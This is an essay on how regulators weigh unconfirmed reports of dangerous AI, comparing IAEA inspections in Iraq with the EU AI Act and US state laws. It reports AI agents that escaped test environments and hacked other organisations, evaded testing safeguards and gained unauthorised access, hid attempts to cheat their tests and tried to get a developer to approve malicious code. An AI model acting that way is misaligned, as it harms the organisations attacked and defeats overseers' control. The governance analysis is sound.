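# How AI governance bodies should act on unverified reports of dangerous capabilities or misuse

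## Routine monitoring, outside reports and the choice between them

An oversight body checks whether states or companies follow a set of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical weapons, and a few national and European offices have begun to do it for artificial intelligence.

Much of what a governance body knows comes from routine monitoring, which consists of regular checks, by agreed methods, on declared sites, materials or models. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium and compare the result with a ledger. An AI regulator might run a fixed set of tests on each model a company is about to release. The rest comes from outside reports, which are information about a possible violation or danger that did not come from the body's own monitoring or from required declarations. An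 outside report may be a satellite photograph from a friendly government, a letter from an employee or a newspaper story. The accused party is the state or company that the report concerns.

Outside reports tend to arrive before anyone can confirm them. If the body acts on a report that turns out to be untrue, it harms the accused party and makes the next warning harder to believe. Waiting is also risky. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

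### Where outside reports come from

States collect intelligence from agents and intercepted messages, and from satellites, sensors and other remote instruments, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Intelligence is often the only way to find an undeclared site. But a state that shares its conclusion usually withholds the evidence, so the governance body cannot check the reasoning.

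Open sources include commercial satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and job advertisements. Anyone can re-examine them, which is a great advantage, but they mostly show only what is visible from outside. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline IRAQ* (2004) that satellite images helped inspectors to prepare but were "far from sufficient" to establish whether nuclear work was going on. A photograph of a data centre similarly shows only the size of the building and perhaps its power supply. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) describes early research suggesting that outsiders may learn to tell AI training from other computing by its electricity use, but they still would not know what the trained model can do.

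Whistleblowers can know things that cameras do not record, such as intentions, internal test results and the location of documents. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former supervisor of Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. Baute recounts that Iraq made new declarations and handed over large quantities of documents without waiting to hear what Kamel would reveal. Most insiders see far less than Kamel did. An engineer may know one project well but misread its purpose, or may have a grudge. Identifying the engineer to the employer so that it can respond to the allegation may end the engineer's career.

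Competitors understand the technology and may notice that a rival's results do not fit its stated methods, but they also gain from the rival's trouble. The Lowy Institute similarly notes that a country with its own frontier AI laboratories might go easy on them as an inspector, or use an inspection to spy on others. A competitor's complaint deserves the same suspicion, but it should be checked rather than discarded.

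Journalists can interview several people and check their accounts against documents before publishing. But readers rarely learn who the sources were, and five articles may all rely on the same one. Unlike a confidential tip, publication also warns the accused party.

### What routine monitoring missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Twice a year the agency's inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Leslie Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams that the IAEA sent after the Gulf War, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

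On 27 November 1990, while Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). A year later, the same minister said that the regular inspections had shown no significant diversion but that Iraq had got round them (Hansard, 1991). Both statements can be true because the inspectors were checking a list from which Iraq had omitted its secret programme.

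After Iraq's defeat, a UN Security Council resolution of April 1991 required it to accept inspections of any site. Iraq first declared that it had nothing to report. The IAEA team that arrived in May found bombed buildings stripped of equipment and signs of burned records. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for such a factory, but they could not say what it was for.

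Intelligence from reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqi crews had dug up large buried discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away as soon as the team had left. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya and helped identify a method the project had used, which separates uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The discs were magnets for this process. In late June a second team arrived unannounced at a military camp, and the guards kept it out. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the separation equipment.

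On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. According to Thorne, its declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq had also produced and separated plutonium, without declaring it, in safeguarded facilities in the checked quarter of Tuwaitha. The quantity was tiny, about six grams.

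Baute says the design of the system let the programme run undetected for a decade. Governments had assumed that treaty members would keep their promises, so they asked the IAEA to verify declarations and gave it few ways to look for what a state had left out. More visits to the same buildings would probably have changed little, because a state that means to cheat knows where the inspectors go.

Accounts differ on how much the IAEA could have known about Iraq's nuclear programme before the war. A former inspector writes in a 2023 history for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that the United States had extensive intelligence on the programme and that much of it was available in newspapers and other publications. Washington knew, and the IAEA did not, that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also a major secret producer of refined uranium ore. American aircraft bombed the plant on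 the third night of the air campaign. Thorne remembers only press speculation without hard information, and says that what governments held reached the inspectors after the war in "sanitized" form. The two accounts can both be true if the useful details existed but governments kept them to themselves. Baute, too, thinks the agency would have learned more if it could have combined open sources with what states knew.

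### What outside reports got wrong

The 1991 intelligence from governments was good but incomplete. It led the first team to look for a programme based on centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq did have one, but it later declared that most of its effort had gone into enriching uranium with magnets.

Things went much worse when outside reports were the only source. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. In that time, Baute writes, people took the gloomiest readings of vague intelligence at face value. Human sources could embellish or invent stories that nobody could verify, many of which inspectors on the ground could have settled easily. When inspections resumed in November 2002, the IAEA worked through most of the concerns that governments had raised within three months. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, its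 director general told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors withdrew that month, ahead of the invasion. Baute is defending his own office, but the US-led Iraq Survey Group, which had strong reason to find weapons, found nothing to contradict him.

Outside reports can be mistaken, and their sources can also have motives for making an accusation. A government may want a war or a trade advantage, and a dismissed employee may want revenge. Such a motive does not make a report false, but the report might have been made even if nothing had happened. The need to protect sources makes these reports harder to assess. A state that shares an agent's full account may lose the agent, so it shares a summary. The oversight body then cannot judge the source, and the accused party cannot answer evidence it has not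 seen.

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, treats the two kinds of information as complementary in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014). Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, and international inspectors have the legitimacy to confirm or disprove them on site. Arms-control agreements generally allow the agencies to share what they find, though the practice is controversial. Events in Iraq in 1991 support his view. Inspectors used the photographs to decide where to look, and they brought back evidence that Iraq could no longer deny.

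### What a body can do with a report

Belief and disbelief are not the only choices. The possible responses run roughly from the cheapest to the most costly:

1. File the report and wait. This costs almost nothing if the report is false. If it is true, the danger continues, though a later report may match the one on file.
2. Ask the accused party. A question costs some staff time and gives an innocent party the chance to clear things up. It also gives a guilty one notice.
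3. Test or inspect. The body runs its own tests on a model or sends people to a site. It needs access, and access exposes secrets.
4. Restrict. The body, or a government, suspends an activity or a product while the question is open.
5. Publish. The body names the accused party and states what it believes. It can correct a mistake later, but it cannot make people forget the charge.
6. Punish, with fines, sanctions or referral to a higher authority. The IAEA's board reported Iraq to the Security Council on 18 July 1991, eleven days after Iraq's own admission.

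The risks of inspection have prevented agreement before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity for espionage. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations, and the treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

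Restrictions can spread further than anyone intended. In June 2026 the US government, worried by a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on two Anthropic models, ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to them. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The episode left questions about the evidence behind the government's order and how anyone could review it. It also shows that the list is only in approximate order, since a shutdown that long may well hurt a company more than a critical public statement.

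A body should be surer that a report is true before it punishes someone than before it asks a question. The standard of proof is how sure it must be. The related action threshold is the lowest probability that the report is true at which a given measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. To use either, the body needs some estimate of that probability.

### How far one report should move a belief

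Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99: one chance that the allegation is true against 99 that it is false. The rule is

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a company is hiding a dangerous model, then receives an outside report that is 20 times more probable if the company is hiding one than if it isn't. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%.

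Many people find this surprisingly low, and counting cases may help. Imagine 10,000 companies, of which 100 are hiding something. Suppose 40% of the guilty companies and 2% of the innocent ones draw a report, which is the same ratio of 20. That makes 40 true reports and 198 false ones. The false reports outnumber the true ones because there are 99 times as many innocent companies as guilty ones.

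So a fairly good report can make an allegation about 17 times more probable and still leave it much more likely to be false than true. But a one-in-six chance of a serious danger is too high to ignore.

The same report raises a prior of 0.1% to about 2% and a prior of 10% to 69%, so two governments can agree on how reliable a source is and still disagree sharply about the accused party. The source's motives affect the likelihood ratio. If a competitor would complain about an innocent rival half as often as about a guilty one, the ratio is 2, and its complaint raises a prior of 1% to only 2%.

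The arithmetic also shows the value of corroboration by evidence that does not depend on the same source. A second, independent report with a ratio of 20 would raise the 17% to about 80%, while a second newspaper article based on the same former employee would barely change it. In real cases all these inputs are judgments, and the reliability of the result depends on how good those judgments are.

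### Why AI makes the choice harder

Unreleased models may have dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. An inspector who examined only released products would have missed the unreleased model, much as nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha saw only the buildings Iraq had declared.

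Evidence about AI is also less durable. Iraq tried to blow up its magnets, but Thorne notes that the metal was too thick even for modern explosives. A model is a set of files, which a company can copy to another country or delete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* identifies computing hardware as easier to monitor, because it is physical, bulky and held by few organisations. But the amount of hardware is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the board adds that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for their developers.

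AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA. As of early December 2026, no worldwide body has the power to inspect an AI company. Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September, asking UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised alert systems and confidential channels for whistleblowers, but no inspections. Neither the United States nor China signed either text. The two countries have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The powers that do exist are national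 or European. They include those of the EU's AI Office, which can receive reasoned warnings, known as qualified alerts, from a scientific panel.

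## What AI oversight bodies can do with a report today

The European Union probably has the most detailed procedure for handling outside reports about AI. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, so there are only a few months of experience to learn from.

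### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The European Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two years. Most work in universities, according to its *AI scientific panel* page, and none may have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

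The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs to the class with systemic risk, according to the text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 90* page. That class consists mainly of models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert about class membership could reveal a large model that a company has failed to declare.

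The alert must give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Article 90 does not require corroboration, and "reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". The one-in-six chance in the earlier example of a hidden model would arguably meet it. The requirement that the risk be "concrete" and "identifiable" may be harder to meet, since general unease about powerful models does not identify a risk.

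The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel decides. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but sending it takes a simple majority, or 31 votes in a panel of 60. The regulation provides payment only for work the AI Office requests, so members who pursue a suspicion independently are apparently unpaid. Although an alert doesn't require much certainty, a member with an excellent source still has to persuade 30 colleagues, perhaps without revealing who the source is.

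The panel can try to get company documents first, but this takes time. The rapporteur, the member leading the task, needs support from a third of the panel before asking the AI Office to have the Commission request them. The office then has two weeks to respond. It can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and it can withhold the documents if it doubts they would be kept secure. Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may read what the company sends. Most members voting on an alert would therefore rely on a description of evidence they had not seen, as inspectors do when a government shares only a summary of its intelligence.

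### Two weeks from a complete alert

The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, starting when the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the office asks for more detail on 10 March, and the panel replies on 30 March, the deadline moves from 15 March to 13 April. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office may ask. Asking again is sensible when an alert lacks a vital fact, but an office short of staff could also do it to gain time.

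The office then either starts a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or closes the alert. Before starting a measure, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three members of the panel then advise the Commission on what to do. The formal outcomes do not include the least demanding response listed earlier, keeping a plausible report on file until more evidence appears. An official who cannot confirm an alert but does not want to dismiss it therefore has some reason to at least send the company a question.

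No qualified alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work since early October and mentions none. The panel could still have issued one that was not made public. The regulation's list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish does not name alerts, and an alert containing a company's secrets might well stay confidential.

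### What the Commission can demand

The three articles give the Commission progressively stronger powers over the provider of a general-purpose model:

1. Request documents and information (Article 91). The provider must hand over its technical documentation and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether it is complying. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
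2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). The AI Office can run its own tests or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
3. Require changes (Article 93). The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

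The AI Office normally evaluates a model's compliance when the company's answers have proved insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, without waiting for insufficient answers. It must consult the Board first.

The Act also requires more evidence for harsher measures, though not consistently. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not set this condition for withdrawing a model from the market, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the more drastic step. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic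 wegen KI-Angriffen*.

None of the three articles allows officials to search a company's offices. Under competition law, Commission officials can arrive unannounced and copy files, and the law firm Orrick (2024) draws lessons from that law for companies facing the AI Act. With a general-purpose model, officials depend on the provider to give them access to the right version through the right interface. A company could hide a model by leaving it out of its answers, as Iraq left its secret buildings out of its declarations.

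Even so, the Commission is better placed than it was earlier in 2026, when a company could refuse its requests for access to a model without penalty. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with cybersecurity capabilities, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. Only the British AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been able to test Mythos directly.

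### Complaints and whistleblowers

People outside the scientific panel who have information about an AI company can use the AI Office's complaint tool or whistleblower tool, and Verdict reports that confidentiality measures cover all submissions. The Act also gives companies that build products on someone else's model the right to lodge a reasoned complaint against the model's provider. These companies are often well placed to notice that a model does not behave as its documentation describes, though some will also have a commercial dispute with the provider.

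The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives employees legal protection, which the AI Act extends to reports of breaches of its own rules. Employees are protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it, even if they turn out to be honestly mistaken. Protection is more limited for employees who go public, such as by talking to a newspaper. The directive covers them mainly when an official report has not led to appropriate action in time, when the danger to the public is imminent, or when an official report would probably lead to retaliation or a cover-up.

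This test decides whether the employee deserves protection. It does not tell the AI Office how likely the report is to be true.

The AI Office can question a company without waiting for the panel. It can act on a tip, a newspaper article or a company's own admission, and its first cases began without any known alert from the panel.

### The first requests for information

The incidents behind those cases became public in July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came from a system, built on two OpenAI models, that had left its closed test environment. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

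The UN's scientific panel on AI later examined the OpenAI case. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents. They also bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet and administrator accounts. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700, possibly because it counts a different part of the episode.

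OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public. In Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), an official said the companies would send more information and the Commission would then see whether to follow up "more formally". The Commission's power to follow up formally began two days after the officials spoke.

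The first formal requests for information went out later in August, but accounts of the date differ. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman as saying that companies had been sent the requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the rules that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made on the weekend of 29 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions the post and reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. The 24 August date is consistent with the other evidence, but the Commission's own statements establish only that it sent the requests by 26 August.

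One set of questions, for developers of advanced models, covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other, for companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered how they were complying with copyright rules. Mondaq applies the Commission's figure of more than 30 companies to the copyright questions alone, while other reports apply it to both sets together.

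Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen elaborated to journalists in Lisbon on 9 November, saying that the companies' incident reports did not give a full picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

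The Commission had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on Friday, 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel contributed questions, so the Commission could use its expertise without a vote on an alert.

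These questions are useful only if the companies know the answers. A company asked to list every time a model escaped can list only the escapes it noticed. The British AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its own tests in late July. Wright recounts that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that one of them tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team found out from anonymised internet traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. If someone had sent the testers a written question an hour earlier, they might have honestly answered that nothing was wrong.

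In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories make the related point that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This seems right, because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only after it discovers that the answer was misleading.

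The Commission does not describe its requests for information as an investigation, though some news reports already do. Such a request is a step before formal proceedings, and a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which carries this statement, also cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

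### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The models were being tested when they broke out, and at least one of OpenAI's was unreleased. If the exclusion covers the incidents, the Commission has no legal basis to demand answers about what happened inside the laboratory.

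A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

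The wording of the Act gives the Commission some support, though no court has decided the point. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. Including "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The companies can answer that a firm becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, so its duty to address risks from development starts at release.

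On the official's reading, the rules would not cover an outside warning that an unreleased model is about to escape until the model had escaped. This would leave an oversight body in its weakest legal position while there is still time to prevent harm, which is when a report is most useful.

### State laws and federal agreements in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Office of Emergency Services must maintain a channel for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

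The definition is narrow. It covers theft of model files or loss of control, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts too, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody could easily fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face attack might qualify because the UN panel found that the agents had concealed attempts to cheat in their tests, but OpenAI would have grounds to dispute whether it does.

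Large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. These summaries come from the companies rather than from outsiders, but the state can compare a tip with them. A whistleblower's account of an alarming internal test is more significant if the company's last summary left the test out.

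SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. An accountant or salesperson who finds the same evidence must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

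The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law does not let the state test a model, enter a laboratory or block a release. Because it is a disclosure law, a company that truthfully reported a serious risk could comply and continue its work.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's labour law, which protects those who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or endangering public health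 or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body. This requirement may give a guilty company time to prepare.

The federal government mostly tests frontier models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements in August 2024 with the body now known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Its staff could use that access to check an outside report quickly, and willing engineers may tell them more than a reluctant legal department would tell a regulator. But a company can withdraw its cooperation when a report is most embarrassing. The government can also act much more forcefully, as it did in June when it abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. There is no settled public procedure for moving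 from an informal request to an order like that.

### Reports that cross borders

A report about a laboratory in another country is harder to pursue. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, through which either government could question or warn the other. If an attack by an escaped model looks like an attack by a state, a prompt explanation may prevent retaliation. But a channel by itself does not oblige either government to answer truthfully or to let anyone inspect a laboratory.

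The institution that 22 leaders called for that month would go further. It would enable verification, set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", in the words of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by dpa-AFX. If neither the developer nor its government announced that a model had crossed a threshold, the institution would have to learn of it from an outside report.

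The EU has backed the call. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the United States opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and that President Donald Trump has dismissed AI's existential risks as a "hoax". Without the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a verification body could collect reports about their models but could not compel either company to give it access. For now, the UN's scientific panel can study an incident and publish its findings. Guterres encouraged experts from the laboratories to engage with the panel, but their participation is voluntary.

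### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The official channels described so far all belong to bodies mainly concerned with whether a company has broken a rule or had an accident. A model can also turn out to be dangerous when neither has happened. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a system for such cases. A dual-use capability is one with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as skill at finding software flaws.

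The proposal is modelled on how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker in private, often through a coordinating body, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. In the AI version, "finders" would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator. Reporting might be mandatory for developers and voluntary for others. The coordinator would pick out the noteworthy reports and pass them to "defenders", the government agencies and companies able to analyse the danger further or respond to it.

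Suppose a university laboratory finds that a new model can plan a working attack on the control systems of water plants. Under this design, the laboratory would send its evidence to the coordinator, who might ask a government testing team to repeat the experiment, then warn the water utilities and the developer. Nobody would have to prove that the developer had done anything wrong, and the utilities could start strengthening their systems while the tests continued. Acting on an unconfirmed report can do little harm here, because a false alarm would waste some staff time and lead to a few unnecessary repairs rather than damage a company's reputation.

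The clearinghouse design also has weaknesses. A collection of evidence about what the most dangerous models can do would be an attractive target for spies. Defenders who received too many weak reports would start to ignore them. Some capabilities also have no quick defence. For example, nobody can make a population immune to a new pathogen in a few weeks. In those cases somebody has to be able to restrict the model, which a clearinghouse cannot do on its own.

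Parts of this system now exist. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern. The official channels in California and the EU collect some of the same information. But companies run the Forum for themselves, and no public body yet appears to do the whole job of accepting capability reports from anyone, checking them and passing them to the people who could prepare.

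### Testing the system on the Axios report

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some of the insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

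This is a typical outside report. Its anonymous sources may know a great deal, but a regulator cannot tell from the article how many of them saw the test results and how many heard about them from colleagues. The companies' replies do not settle whether the report is true, though neither company flatly denied it.

The EU's AI Office could most easily act on the report by requesting information. It was already waiting for answers about containment failures and models that are hard to monitor, so it could also ask for the internal test results behind the staff's fears. The scientific panel could strengthen the case with a qualified alert if 31 members agreed on a particular model and a concrete risk to Europe. Going beyond information requests would be difficult. The Commission official interprets the Act as not applying while a model is still in testing, so either company could contest a demand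 to evaluate it. The Office also couldn't use its power to withdraw a model from the market if the model had never been placed there.

The Commission would be in a much stronger position if a company tried to release such a model. AWP reports that Virkkunen has said companies' warnings about their own systems could be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Once a model is on sale in Europe, the Commission can use all its powers. But some staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which is where the Commission's authority over the most capable models would be most in doubt.

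In California, the emergency office could compare the article with the companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The attorney general could investigate whether either company had broken SB 53, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Neither office could order a halt. The employees would be better protected if they took their evidence to the attorney general, because SB 53 does not cover conversations with journalists. Those in safety jobs who can describe a particular failed test would probably meet the "reasonable cause" standard, but colleagues with only a general worry might not.

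New York's law was not yet in force. Federal testers could ask to see the models under their voluntary agreements, and the British AI Security Institute could also ask, but both would need the companies' consent. The federal government might also find a legal way to impose a restriction, as it did in June.

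## How nuclear inspectors turn intelligence into questions and inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the AI Office's problem for more than thirty years. They receive reports of dangerous activity at sites the accused state has not declared, and they cannot inspect those sites at will. The IAEA is in a stronger position than any AI regulator, because most countries have agreed by treaty to let its inspectors in. But its access to undeclared sites depends heavily on the state's cooperation. North Korea, Syria and Iran each withheld that cooperation, and the agency had to decide how far it could act on information from other governments.

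### The right to ask and the right to enter

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and 176 had done so by 2020, according to *IAEA Safeguards* by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues. The IAEA's model text for these agreements gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material the government has not declared. Hibbs and colleagues point out that the agency's earlier focus on declared sites, which Iraq exploited, was its practice rather than a legal requirement. In February 1992, the agency's 35-state board of governors confirmed that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct.

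Inspectors need outside reports to find what a country has left out of its declarations. The IAEA's founding statute asks members to pass on information they think would help the agency. The agency can therefore lawfully accept intelligence, but members decide what to share.

Getting into a suspected building is harder. Routine inspections go to agreed points in declared facilities. If the state's information and explanations are not adequate for the agency to do its job, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover other places, but the state still has to agree. If it refuses, the director general, who heads the agency, can go to the board. The board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay, even during a formal dispute, but nobody can force entry.

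If the refusal continues, the IAEA's model text lets the board find that inspectors cannot confirm that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, and report the state to the UN Security Council. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The board does not have to show that the state diverted anything, so a state that blocks inspectors can be reported without anyone having proved the original allegation.

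The agency has rarely used special inspections. Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, counted only two cases up to 2011: one in Romania in 1992, at the government's request, and one that North Korea rejected in 1993.

In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that states may choose to sign. Those that do must declare more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The protocol bars the agency from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically" and provides for selective visits, according to the text quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

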